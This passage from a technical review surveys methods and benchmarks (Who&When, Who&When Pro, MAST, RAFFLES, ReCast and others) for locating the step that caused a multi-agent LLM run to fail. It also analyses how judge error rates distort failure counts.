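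Errors early in a run remained the hardest to find. In Magentic-One runs, the judge found 52% of the decisive steps that came late, 19% of those in the middle and 8% of the early ones. A bad plan at the start often looks reasonable until several agents have acted on it, whereas a late mistake tends to contradict something nearby. Complete inputs help a judge understand a step, but the judge still has to connect that step with a result dozens of steps later.

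Rerunning the system helped only a little. For each of up to three suspected steps, the judge described a correct output. The software then replayed the run, changed the input at that step and let the agents continue for three more steps. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of about six traces. The researchers stopped after three steps because correcting one step often failed to save the whole run. Their test therefore shows whether the agents briefly behave better, and many steps that are not decisive would pass it.

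The figures also depend on how the experimenter prepares the logs. GPT-4o located the decisive step more often when it read the whole trace (28%) than with the step-by-step protocol (17%) or binary search (13%). *ReCast* ran the whole-trace and step-by-step protocols on 175 of the traces with newer models and found the opposite. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 29% on the CaptainAgent runs and 16% on the Magentic-One runs step by step, but 15% and 8% with the whole trace, where GPT-4o had scored at least 22% on both. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at reading traces, so the two experiments probably differ in what each log contained or how they counted the steps.

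### A judge that can run code

Some questions about a failure are easier to answer if the judge can investigate as well as read. When a coding agent fails a benchmark task, the fault may lie with the agent or with the task, which may have an ambiguous description, an unreliable test or a broken environment. Hu, Shukla and Huang built AutoTriage to tell the two apart, as described in *Verifying the Verifiers*. Its judge can execute code, run the tests and analyse the error logs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the coding environment.

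Human annotators agreed with one another on this question (kappa 0.929). Hu and colleagues tested each of three models with only the log text, as an agent with read-only access, and with the full sandbox. The best of the nine combinations, GPT-5.2 Codex in the sandbox, reached a kappa of 0.833 with the human labels.

This is far better than any result on TraceElephant, but the task is easier in two ways. The judge chooses from a short list of causes instead of dozens of steps, and software tests can settle many cases. There is no test to run when a web-browsing agent misreads a page, although a judge for the census run could open the Birch page and find 38,900 there.

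Sandbox access helped some models more than others. The weaker models blamed the task too often because they came up with plausible defences of the agent instead of looking for the cause. Suppose the task is at fault in 20 of 100 failures. A judge that recognises all 20 but also wrongly blames the task in 15 of the other 80 will report 35 faulty tasks. Running it on more failures won't correct this, because the mistakes all inflate the count of faulty tasks.

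### Planting an error in a successful run

Liu and colleagues start from runs that worked. Their procedure for each trace is:

1. Take a run in which the agents solved the task.
2. Replay it exactly, up to a chosen step.
3. Insert an error at that step.
4. Let the agents continue from there, and keep the run only if it now fails.

In a hypothetical census run, the web searcher correctly reports 38,900 for Birch and the planner submits the correct answer, 6,400. The software replays steps 1 and 2, changes the searcher's report at step 3 to 31,200, and lets the agents continue. If the checker opens the Birch page and corrects the figure, the run succeeds and the builders discard it. If the planner submits 14,100, they keep the run, and they already know the agent, step and type of error because they planted it.

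Planting errors fits the definition of a decisive error better than human labelling does, because the corrected run exists, whereas human labellers have to imagine it. The method also scales. Who&When Pro has 12,326 failed traces, 67 times as many as Who&When. At the pace of the Who&When experts, people would have needed about 5,600 hours to label the Pro traces.

The tasks come from 26 benchmarks and include images and video as well as text. *ReCast* counts 18 types of error and 15 agent frameworks. Most of the roughly 6,250 text traces come from single-agent systems. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses only the 1,750 multi-agent traces because attribution on the rest is "nearly saturated".

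Although the errors were planted, *DeFA* notes that some traces have several acceptable answers, and that the official scoring gives credit for matching any of them.

### How judges score on planted errors

*DeFA* ran the same three models with the same three protocols on all 184 Who&When logs and on 300 text traces from Who&When Pro. Step accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Protocol | Errors | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
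| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole trace | Natural | 17.9 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| Whole trace | Planted | 69.7 | 68.3 | 71.7 |
| Step by step | Natural | 27.2 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Step by step | Planted | 69.0 | 66.0 | 71.7 |
| Binary search | Natural | 31.5 | 34.8 | 37.5 |
| Binary search | Planted | 64.3 | 68.3 | 70.3 |

On planted errors, neither the model nor the protocol made much difference. With 300 traces, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about five points, so the table can't show which model or protocol is best. *DeFA* measured agent accuracy on the 89 traces from multi-agent frameworks, where it ranged from 56% to 75%. Images and video did not make the faulty step harder to find. On 70 image traces and 30 video traces, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 had step accuracies between 61% and 69%.

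*ReCast* tested smaller or cheaper models on 1,251 text traces. The models scored 60% to 64% when they read one step at a time, which is fairly close to *DeFA*'s results. When they read the whole trace, they scored only 21% to 33%, compared with 26% for random guessing. A judge that finds most errors step by step is unlikely to do no better than chance on the whole trace. Step numbering is again the likelier explanation, since *DeFA* converted every judge's answers to the benchmark's own numbering before scoring. The step-by-step figures are therefore safer to rely on, and they put plain judges at 60% to 70% on planted errors.

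### Why planted errors are easier to find

In the table, step accuracy is between about two and nearly five times as high with labels that nobody can dispute as with the human labels in Who&When. But the two datasets differ in more than their labels, so the human labels may not fully explain the low scores on Who&When.

The most important difference between the planted traces and the natural logs is length. Random guessing finds 26% of the planted errors, compared with 16% of the decisive steps in the algorithm-generated Who&When logs and 6% in the hand-crafted ones, so the planted traces must be shorter. *DeFA*'s method, which maps how each step uses earlier ones before choosing the decisive step, found 52.7% of the natural decisive steps and 80.3% of the planted ones with GLM-5.2. On the natural logs, its accuracy was 17.2% for those with 33 to 130 steps and 45.8% for those with 11 to 32,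 which implies about 62% for the 131 logs with ten steps or fewer. On planted traces of 6 to 8 steps, it was 67.6%. At these similar lengths, the gap shrinks from 28 points to about 6, which is within the margin of error.

Plain judges do much better on planted errors than on natural failures, even when the logs are short. Reading step by step, GPT-5.6 Luna found 64% of the planted errors but only 32% of the decisive steps in the algorithm-generated logs. This may be because everything before a planted error comes from a successful run, so a judge that stops at the first bad step will usually be right. In a natural failure, the agents have often made several mistakes before the decisive one, and the same judge stops too early. *DeFA*'s method also examines what happened after each suspicious step, so it should depend less on the early steps being free of mistakes.

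The tasks also differ, because a builder can plant an error only in a task the agents can solve, while many natural failures come from tasks that were too hard for them. Every failure in Who&When Pro has a single action that ruined the run, but some natural failures do not, as Naagarajan and Streif found for their customer-service agent.

A planted error may also look out of place. Bi and colleagues try to prevent this in AgentErrata, another dataset of planted errors, by having a model check whether a trace suits a type of error before they insert one. This makes the error plausible in context, but doesn't ensure that agents would make it on their own.

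There is some evidence that planted errors have recognisable traits. *ReCast* trained a detector on part of Who&When Pro, and it found 91% of the errors in the rest. The same design, trained on natural failures from a different dataset, found 45% of the decisive steps in the algorithm-generated Who&When logs and 33% in the hand-crafted ones. The detector may have learned how the pipeline writes its errors or where it tends to put them. For example, the first step is the planted error in only 7% of traces, far below the rate expected from random guessing, so a detector can improve its accuracy by avoiding that step. The same concern applies to judges such as *AgenTracer*, which was trained partly on planted errors.

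The files can also reveal the answer. *BLADE* (2026), which tests several attribution methods on both kinds of failure, had to remove metadata that showed where the errors were.

### What a failed rerun establishes

Because the original run succeeded, a failed continuation is good evidence that the planted error caused the failure, but it is not proof. The agents might recover from the error and then fail for another reason. Suppose they recover half the time, and a tenth of the recovered runs fail anyway. Out of 100 planted errors, 50 runs fail because of the error and 5 because of something else, so 5 of the 55 labels in the finished dataset, or about 9%, are wrong. To measure how often runs fail for other reasons, a builder would have to continue the original run several times from the same step without the error and count the failures.

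Chance can strongly affect whether a run succeeds. In one set of runs for *ReplayRCA*, three failures looked systematic, but replays without a repair succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time.

A developer also can't use a planted dataset to learn how common each type of error is. The builders decide how many of each type to plant, and the agents' ability to recover then determines how many remain. *OrchestraBench* (2026) planted five of MAST's failure modes in a chain of arithmetic steps. When a tool call went wrong, the agent always recovered by doing the sum by hand, but it never recovered from polluted context or from acting too early. The pattern held for three Claude models of different strengths, with 150 runs each. A dataset built by planting equal numbers of these errors and keeping only the failures would contain no tool errors, however often agents make them in practice.

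Natural failures pass through the same filter, since a tool error that the agent repairs does not produce a failed run either. The planted dataset does not show how often agents make each error unprompted. It is more useful for measuring how often a judge recognises each type. Who&When Pro has an average of 685 traces per type, while the human labels released with MAST cover 19 traces in total. But recall measured on short traces with one clean error is probably higher than it would be on real traces. The benchmark also contains only failed runs, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a judge would report an error in a successful run.

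### Finding the step but misnaming the error

Judges were much worse at naming a planted error's type than at finding the step where it occurred. On *DeFA*'s text traces, they named the right type 24% to 28% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing among the 18 types. The whole-trace judges found the right step in about 70% of the traces, so in at least 41% they found the right step but named the wrong type. On image and video traces, judges named the right type 32% to 42% of the time.

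Some of these mistakes may come from overlapping categories rather than from the judge. The known type of a planted error is only the one the pipeline was set to plant. If a searcher reports 31,200 when the page has 38,900, a reader could reasonably call it a hallucination or a misread result. People would have to label a sample of the planted errors without knowing the intended types to show how much of the 70% to 75% error rate comes from this overlap. Until then, the result is a reason for caution when using a judge to count failure modes.

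Judges also sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. In *ReplayRCA*, one judge received the same prompt twice for each of 62 failures and chose the same step in 74% of them. Rewording the prompt lowered agreement only slightly, to 71%. A judge that agrees with itself 74% of the time can match a single fixed label at most 86% of the time on average, however good the labels are. Some of these differences may be harmless, since two different steps can both be worth repairing, but an engineer who runs the judge once will not know whether a second run would have chosen a different step.

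## Methods built to raise step accuracy

The three protocols of 2025 rarely found the decisive step in Who&When, in either the short, algorithm-generated logs or the long, hand-crafted ones. Later methods make the judge defend its choice, shorten the part of the log it searches, train a model on failed runs, or read the judge's internal activity instead of its answer.

Two simple techniques set a baseline for these methods. The first, numbering the steps in the prompt, had already more than doubled GPT-4o's step accuracy. The second is guessing by position alone. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2025) report in *RAFFLES* that the labeled decisive step is the second entry in 34 of the 126 short logs, so a program that always named the second entry would score 27%. On the long logs, always naming the most common position gets 9 of 58 right, or 15.5%.

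### Making the judge defend its choice

RAFFLES has one model call propose a step and several others review the proposal:

1. The judge reads the log and proposes a step, with separate reasons for three claims: the step contains an error, no earlier error was decisive, and correcting the step would have saved the run.
2. Three other model calls each review one of the reasons and return a confidence from 0 to 100. A fixed rule checks that the proposal matches the log and adds a score of its own.
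3. If the total exceeds 350, the search ends. Otherwise the judge receives the reviews and proposes again.
4. If no proposal passes 350 within the permitted number of rounds, the one with the highest total wins.

On the census run, the judge might first propose step 5, where the checker approved a wrong total. The call that reviews the second claim would return a confidence of perhaps 20, along with the objection that the searcher had already reported the 2011 figure at step 3. The confidence scores would then add up to less than 350, and the judge would probably move to step 3 in the next round.

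With Claude Sonnet 4 in every role, RAFFLES found the decisive step in 65 of the 126 short logs (51.6%). The same model found it in 37 with the whole-trace protocol and 42 with binary search. Some of this gain may come from better counting, because the whole-trace judge had to count the log entries itself. With Llama 3.3 70B, RAFFLES beat the whole-trace judge by 25 percentage points on exact steps, but by only 10 points when answers one step off also counted as correct.

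On the long logs, RAFFLES found 13 of 58 steps (22.4%) in two rounds and 16 (27.6%) in five. The paper correctly claims over 20% on these logs, but binary search with the same model also exceeded 20%, finding 12 steps (20.7%). The reviews can't correct a mistake that the reviewing calls share with the judge, and in about a fifth of the short logs and a sixth of the long ones, the same wrong step survived both rounds. Two rounds cost about $0.12 for a short log and $0.31 for a long one.

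ECHO, presented in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025), uses a panel of analysts instead of a critic. It is designed for logs that are too long to examine closely from end to end. For each step, pattern-matching code prepares a view of the log that shows neighbouring steps in full, steps two or three away as key decisions, steps four to six away as short summaries, and the rest as milestones. Three analysts, drawn at random from six roles such as "conservative" and "skeptical", then judge the run separately, and a vote weighted by their confidence decides the answer.

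ECHO with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27.2% on the short logs, no better than always naming the second entry, and 26.8% on the long ones. An earlier version, in which each analyst named the agent and the step in one answer, scored 44.4% on the short logs and 21.8% on the long ones. Splitting these into two questions therefore lowered accuracy on the short logs but raised it on the long ones, by about three logs. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that splitting helps only when the log is long enough to strain the model. Using six analysts instead of three brought no improvement.

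A panel of judges probably works best when its members vote independently. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), the agents of the failed system voted on which component was at fault, but not on which step. Independent votes beat a single judge in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, they tended to agree on the same component, often the wrong one, and letting them question each other did not fix this.

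### Narrowing the search first

Experienced programmers rarely read a log from the first line, and *Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues) copies this habit in two stages. The first stage produces a list of suspicious steps, at most three for a short log and five for a long one. The list can come from running the step-by-step protocol without stopping at the first error, or from looking for agents that act outside their role, such as a worker that ends the run, and commanders that keep repeating an instruction. In the second stage, the judge rereads the whole log with the list in its prompt.

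GPT-4o gave 42 correct answers on the 126 short logs (33.3%) and 15 on the 54 long ones (27.8%) when the list of suspicious steps came from looking for the two patterns. As a control, Sun and colleagues also filled the list with random steps, which led to 40 correct answers on the short logs and 8 on the long ones. Choosing the steps carefully therefore added only two correct answers on the short logs, and most of the improvement there over the whole-trace protocol's 13.5% must have come from something else in the prompt. Step numbers are a likely candidate, because the list refers to steps by number. On the long logs, choosing the steps carefully added seven correct answers, so the choice did matter there.

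*Fault Localization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Pachedzhiev, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from TU Delft, reports less favourable results. It compared two-stage judging on the long logs with a judge that read the whole trace once. A model that picked five reference steps included the decisive one more often than random selection did, but the final answers were no better than those of the plain judge. The best selector, which first built a pool of possible sources of the failure, gave a modest gain but used more than four times as many tokens. Sun and colleagues had measured their gain against the published whole-trace score of 3.5%, which was easy to beat because it came from a prompt without step numbers.

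The thesis found that a list helps only if it directs the judge to earlier steps where the trouble began. ErrorProbe, developed by Li, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Self-Improving Error Diagnosis in Multi-Agent Systems*, searches for such steps directly. It starts from the visible failure, traces the flow of information back through the messages, and hides everything that did not feed into the failure. For example, if the census planner had also asked for the name of Alder's mayor, ErrorProbe would hide that search. One agent then proposes explanations, a second has to support each with evidence, for example by rerunning the code, and a third decides. Li and colleagues report that the method improves step accuracy more than agent accuracy.

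### Learning from failed runs

General-purpose models have been trained on few labelled failures, and Who&When contains only 184, so training a specialist judge requires generating more data. *AgenTracer* does this by replaying failed runs with a corrected action to find a step that saves them, and by planting errors in successful runs. Reinforcement learning on these examples produced AgenTracer-8B, a judge with eight billion parameters. It scored 37.3% on the short logs and 20.7% on the long ones. Giving it the correct answer raised the short-log score to 42.9% but did not change the long-log score. The model is not public, so other researchers cannot run it to check these figures.

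StepFinder produces no text at all. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, first convert each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, using a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. They do the same for the agent's name. A neural network then reads the sequence of embeddings forwards and backwards and gives every step an error score, which two corrections adjust:

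final score = error score + β × (change from the preceding steps) + γ × (position)

The position term falls from 0 at the first step to −1 at the last, so it favours early steps. The method picks the step with the highest final score. StepFinder scored 29.6% on the short logs and 23.0% on the long ones. It took 0.6 seconds per short log and 3.6 per long log, compared with 2.9 and 3.9 for the whole-trace protocol.

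Zhu, Wu and colleagues used a language model to generate 4,168 training traces. They gave it a question, the correct answer, the agent team and a failed run, and it wrote a new failed run with a different mistake, along with the label. As with planted errors, the network may learn patterns specific to the model that wrote the mistakes.

*ReCast* also scores steps without generating text, but it starts from hidden states, the numbers a language model computes for each token at each layer. It runs the log through Qwen3.5-27B, averages the hidden states over each step at eight of the 64 layers, and compresses the result. One part of this keeps the relative pattern of activity, and another records how far the step departs from the average step in successful runs. A small network then takes all the steps together as input and scores each one. Averaged over three training runs, ReCast reached a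 step accuracy of 45.4% on 124 short logs and 33.3% on the 58 long ones.

CHIEF was the strongest competing method in the same experiment. It turns the log into a graph of causes and effects and works backwards through it. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it scored 39.8% and 24.1%, even though it had the correct answer to the task and ReCast did not. ReCast's scores fell only to 38.2% and 30.5% when a 0.8-billion-parameter model replaced its 27-billion-parameter one.

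Two features of ReCast's training may make these results look better than they are. First, it trained on runs from the same two agent systems as Who&When, on public validation questions from the same two benchmarks. Who&When's questions probably come from that pool too, so the network may have trained on other failed attempts at the test questions. Second, its labels came mostly from a vote of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The paper does not report those three models' score on Who&When, which would be the natural comparison. If they match human labels about as often as ReCast does, ReCast's main achievement is to make their judgments much cheaper.

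### What the hidden states contain

If a small network can find the step from a model's hidden states, the model may compute more about the failure than its answer reveals. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested this in seven open-weight models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe, one of the simplest possible classifiers, on the hidden state x at the last token of each step:

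s(x) = w · x + b

The weights w and b come from labelled logs, and the probe's answer is the step with the highest s. The probe beat the best of three prompting methods for every model on both kinds of log. On the short logs, the probes scored 37% to 48% and the prompts 11% to 24%. On the long logs, the probes scored 18% to 29% and the prompts 4% to 18%.

Zheng and colleagues then looked for where the information gets lost. They examined attention heads, the components that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. "Locator" heads attend most to the labelled step in the training logs when the model is about to answer. "Writer" heads contribute most to the step number the model outputs. They propose that the two groups are poorly connected, so the location never reaches the answer.

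To test this, they built the connection by hand, a method they call grafting. Up to five locator heads vote for a step, and the program pushes the output of the writer heads towards that step's number. Grafting needs labels only to find the heads. It also beat the best prompt in all 14 comparisons, but the gains were uneven. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's step accuracy rose from 24% to 38% on the short logs, slightly above its probe, while the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 14% to 30%, far below its probe's 48%.

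These results show that the labels can be predicted from the hidden states, but not that the models had identified the cause of the failure. Hidden states also carry a step's position and the agent's name, and both predict the label in Who&When. For example, the web browser agent is responsible in 33 of the 58 long logs. It is suspicious that a model with half a billion parameters, after grafting, finds the decisive step in 29% of long logs, while RAFFLES with Claude Sonnet 4 finds it in 28%. The study has no control probe that receives only the position and the agent's name, which would show how much of the gain comes from such regularities.

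ReCast found that the decisive step looks much like its neighbours in the last layer of Qwen3.5-27B. On the short logs, its average cosine similarity to the other steps was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. A probe can still work, because it needs only a few directions in which the steps differ. But with at most 126 labels, it is hard to tell a direction that tracks errors from one that tracks the step's position.

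Zheng and colleagues also conclude that larger models alone won't close the gap because, they say, the closed models only modestly outperformed the small ones on the long logs. The difference in their results is more than modest, since with the same plain prompt the closed models reached 25% to 39% on those logs and no small model got above 11%.

### The scores side by side

The table gives step accuracy on Who&When in percent. It also includes FAMAS, which reruns the failed task many times and analyses the runs statistically. The FAMAS figures are the ones Zhu, Hong and colleagues quote.

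| Method | Underlying model | Correct answer given | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best protocol of 2025 | GPT-4o | No | 16.6 | 8.8 |
| Scope first | GPT-4o | No | 33.3 | 27.8 |
| Scope first | DeepSeek-V3 | No | 39.7 | 27.8 |
| ECHO | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 27.2 | 26.8 |
| ECHO | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 28.8 | 28.1 |
| RAFFLES, two rounds | Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 51.6 | 22.4 |
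| RAFFLES, five rounds | Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 51.6 | 27.6 |
| FAMAS | Qwen2.5-72B | No | 23.8 | 41.4 |
| AgenTracer-8B | Own 8B model | No | 37.3 | 20.7 |
| AgenTracer-8B | Own 8B model | Yes | 42.9 | 20.7 |
| StepFinder | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | No | 29.6 | 23.0 |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | 39.8 | 24.1 |
| ReCast | Qwen3.5-27B | No | 45.4 | 33.3 |
| Linear probe | Qwen2.5-7B | Not stated | 47.6 | 28.6 |
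| Plain prompting | GPT-5.6 Terra | Not stated | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Plain prompting | Claude Opus 4.8 | Not stated | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| Plain prompting | Claude Opus 5 | Not stated | 50.8 | 35.7 |

The last three rows come from Zheng and colleagues. Their prompting figures for the small models are identical to their step-by-step results, so they probably used the step-by-step protocol for the large models too. If so, that 2025 protocol with a 2026 model does about as well on the short logs as RAFFLES with an older model, and better on the long logs than every elaborate method except FAMAS.

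### How much 58 logs can show

A score of 20% on the 58 long logs has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 58) = 0.053, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 30%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, is 12% to 32%. The long-log scores of ECHO, RAFFLES, AgenTracer, StepFinder, CHIEF and the scope-first method all lie inside the Wilson interval. For a score of 50% on the 126 short logs, the 95% confidence interval is about 41% to 59%.

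A researcher would need roughly 290 long logs per method to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 20% from one of 30%. Fewer would be enough if both methods ran on the same logs and the researcher compared them log by log, but most papers publish only totals. ReCast's margin of ±1.6 points on the long logs covers the variation between three training runs, but not the uncertainty from testing on a sample of only 58 logs, which is about 12 points either way. Its lead over CHIEF is about five of those 58 logs.

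The test sets also differ. Sun and colleagues used 54 long logs. ReCast dropped two short logs whose labelled step was a tool output. In the mechanistic study, all scores are multiples of 1/63 or 1/28, so Zheng and colleagues probably tested on half of each set and trained on the rest. The long logs they tested on average 29 steps, while Zhu, Hong and colleagues report an average of 51 across all 58, so the tested half may well be easier. If the long test set had 28 logs, the 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 is 11 correct out of 28, with an interval from 24% to 58%.

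Bakish and colleagues ran the whole-trace protocol on all 58 long logs and measured Claude Opus 5's step accuracy at 22.4%. Zheng and colleagues measured it at 35.7%. The published figures are not enough to determine how much of the difference is due to the protocol, the choice of logs or chance.

Who&When has no separate tuning set, so some researchers appear to have tuned their methods on the test data. Sun and colleagues tried lists of three, five, seven and nine steps on the long logs and kept the best. Zhu, Wu and colleagues used grid search to choose different settings for the two kinds of log, and report separate configurations that do best on different measures. When the ReCast team retrained StepFinder on their own data with a single configuration, it scored 22.9% and 19.0% instead of 29.6% and 23.0%.

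A few labels must be wrong. Zhu, Hong and colleagues found three short and three long logs in which the labelled agent did not act at the labelled step. On the long logs, three labels account for five percentage points of accuracy, as much as the gaps between several methods with neighbouring scores.

### Where step accuracy stands in late 2026

Good methods now find the decisive step in the short logs about half the time or somewhat more. The two stronger models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, scored 50.8% and 52.4% with plain prompting. *DeFA*'s results with GLM-5.2 imply a step accuracy of 60–64% on the short logs and 28–36% on the long ones.

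Methods have also improved on the long logs, though this progress is less certain. Scores of 20% to 40% are several times better than chance and than anything from early 2025, but well below the 65% or so that disagreement among people would allow. FAMAS has the highest long-log score in the table, at 41.4%, but it requires rerunning the system many times, which is not always possible. On the short logs it scores 23.8%, less than a judge would score by always naming the second entry.

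These methods are more useful to an engineer when they return a shortlist of steps rather than a single one. ReCast's three highest-scoring steps include the labelled one in 72% of the short logs and 46% of the long ones. On the long logs, its top five include the labelled step 57% of the time, compared with about 30% for five steps picked at random. Reading five steps instead of fifty saves time, but in more than two out of five long logs the engineer would still have to go back to the full log.

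## How labelling errors distort failure counts

Even on short logs, the better methods identify the wrong step about half the time. Failure counts can still be roughly accurate when many labels are wrong, if the errors mostly cancel out.

### Right rankings from wrong labels

The best evidence that judges can rank agents correctly by failure count despite many labelling errors comes from the hand-crafted Who&When logs. All three of Zhang and colleagues' judging protocols ranked the same agent first as the human annotators did, and two also matched the annotators' second. The step-by-step judge ranked the right agent first even though it named the wrong agent in about two thirds of the logs.

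This is less strange than it sounds. Suppose four agents share the blame for 300 failed runs, and the judge names the right one half the time. When it is wrong, it picks one of the other three at random. On average, the counts would be:

| Agent | Responsible | Blamed by the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web browser | 171 | 107 |
| Orchestrator | 75 | 75 |
| Coder | 36 | 62 |
| File reader | 18 | 56 |

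The judge's counts put the agents in the right order. With four agents, any judge that is right more than a quarter of the time will do this over enough runs, provided that it is equally accurate for every agent and spreads its mistakes evenly. A developer deciding which agent to work on first could therefore use a judge that is too inaccurate to trust on a single run. But the agents' shares of the failures are badly wrong. The file reader's share rises from 6% to 19%, and the web browser's falls from 57% to 36%.

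On Who&When, a program that always named the web browser agent would have an agent accuracy of 57% without reading any logs, because the human annotators blamed that agent in 33 of the 58. The best of the three protocols reached 53%. Someone would have to tell the program which agent to name, but the web browser is an easy guess because most of the questions need web searches. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* similarly warns that, on runs that a content filter cut short, a method that learns to blame the web browser for the model provider's error will look good.

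The judges probably named the web browser by mistake more often than they did other agents. If the step-by-step judge had spread its mistakes evenly over four agents, it would have named the web browser in about 16 of the 58 logs, and would have named an agent responsible for a quarter of the failures in 14 or 15. A lead that small could easily disappear by chance, yet all three protocols put the web browser first.

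The match on second place is better evidence, because a program that always names the same agent can't produce it. But a judge that picked the second agent at random from the remaining three would be right a third of the time, and if three judges did this, at least two of them would be right about a quarter of the time.

### The distortion formula

For a failure mode, the judge only decides between present and absent, so one line is enough to describe the distortion:

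reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

The first term is the real cases the judge finds, and the second is the clean traces it wrongly flags. For the judge in the first section's table of 100 traces, the two terms were 3% each, so the judge reported 6%, which matched the true rate. If the next batch had a true rate of 20%, the same judge would report 12.6%.

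Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Any imperfect judge of this kind that does better than chance overstates low rates and understates high ones. The two errors cancel only at one point:

true rate = false-positive rate / (1 − sensitivity + false-positive rate)

In one example, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it above that.

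For rare failures, the false-positive rate matters much more than the sensitivity. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. If that share is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts, about half of its flags are wrong and the reported rate nearly doubles. But missing a tenth of the real violations lowers the reported rate by about a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms. It also treats a sudden rise as suspect until people have checked the flagged posts that contribute most to it.

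A judge with very low sensitivity instead makes the failure count too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitors agents handling transactions and has a sensitivity (recall) of about 0.2. With no false alarms, a reported rate of 10% from such a judge would mean a true rate of about 50%. A reported rate near zero could mean that the agents work well or that the judge misses their failures. Even then, this fivefold correction is rough, because the recall is for patterns of failure and the reported rate is for single turns of conversation.

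### What MAST's accuracy figures imply

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* gives an accuracy of 0.94, a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.833 for o1 with worked examples. It gives no false-positive rate, but the other three numbers imply one. The following calculation is not in the paper. Let p be the share of verdicts that are "present" according to the human labels:

1. o1 misses 23% of the real failures, so its misses are 0.23p of all verdicts.
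2. It finds 0.77p. Since 83.3% of its flags are right, it raises 0.77p / 0.833 = 0.924p flags in total, of which 0.154p are false alarms.
3. Misses and false alarms together make up the 6% of verdicts that are wrong, so 0.23p + 0.154p = 0.06, and p is 15.6%.

False alarms are then 2.4% of all verdicts. Humans chose the label "absent" for 84.4% of verdicts, so the false-positive rate is 2.4 / 84.4, or about 2.9%. These values also imply a kappa of 0.77, which matches the published value.

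If every failure mode had this sensitivity and this false-positive rate, the formula would give:

| True share of traces | Reported share |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 6.6% |
| 11% | 11.0% |
| 30% | 25.1% |
| 50% | 39.9% |

The measured rate is accurate only for failure modes that occur in about 11% of traces. A mode that is 30 times as common as another would look only seven times as common, and one that never occurred would still be counted in about 47 of the 1,642 traces.

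If false alarms were independent, a trace with no failures would have a one in three chance of getting at least one of the fourteen labels. This affects Cemri and Pan's finding that successful runs also contain failures. In their table, successful ChatDev runs average one label each, and false alarms alone would account for about 0.4 of that. The finding is probably still right, but successful runs have fewer failures than the labels suggest.

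### Shares of labels and shares of traces

The formula applies to the share of traces that contain a failure mode. MAST's best-known percentages, such as 15.7% for step repetition and 0.85% for withholding information, must instead be shares of all the labels that o1 assigned. The caption of the figure that presents them calls them the prevalence of each mode, but the fourteen percentages add up to 100. Shares of traces would not generally add up to 100, because one trace can have several modes.

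A failure mode's share of traces can be much larger than its share of labels. Cemri and Pan publish the number of traces with each mode for 400 runs with the open-weight models Qwen and CodeLlama. The judge, o1, marked step repetition in 327 of these traces (82%), but step repetition made up only 17% of the 1,887 labels that o1 assigned.

A failure mode's share of traces is its share of labels multiplied by the average number of labels per trace. A mode with 15.7% of the labels would appear in 31% of traces if the average were two labels per trace, and in 74% if it were 4.7, as in the 400 open-weight runs. A mode with 11% of the labels is therefore not at the point where the errors cancel.

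Each failure mode's share of the labels also depends on how often the other modes are labelled. Suppose o1 marks step repetition in 40 of 100 traces, and premature termination and incorrect verification in 20 each. Their shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. If an engineer then halves the number of traces with step repetition, all three shares become 33%. Premature termination's share has risen, although it still occurs in 20 traces. False alarms for one mode similarly lower the shares of the others.

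Even an exact count of traces would not show what to fix. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* labels 44 runs with incorrect verification and traces each failure to its origin. Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with information that one agent passed on incorrectly, four with a misread observation and two with a defective brief.

### Every failure mode needs its own error rates

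The 2.9% false-positive rate is an average over fourteen modes, and o1's rate for withholding information must be much lower, at least on the 400 open-weight runs. It marked that mode in only two of those runs, but at a 2.9% rate it would have marked about 11 even if no agent had ever withheld anything. Some other modes therefore probably have rates above 2.9%.

Labelling errors are likely to distort counts of step repetition, because people find it hard to agree on what qualifies. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems. Their agreement on the type of component that failed was high, with a kappa of 0.81. For the category of repeated or stalled progress, kappa was 0.37, the lowest of the four categories. Of the 123 category labels added in the final annotation, 86 were for this category. Step repetition is the most common label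 in MAST, so a slightly stricter or looser reading of "unnecessary" repetition could change conclusions about why these systems fail.

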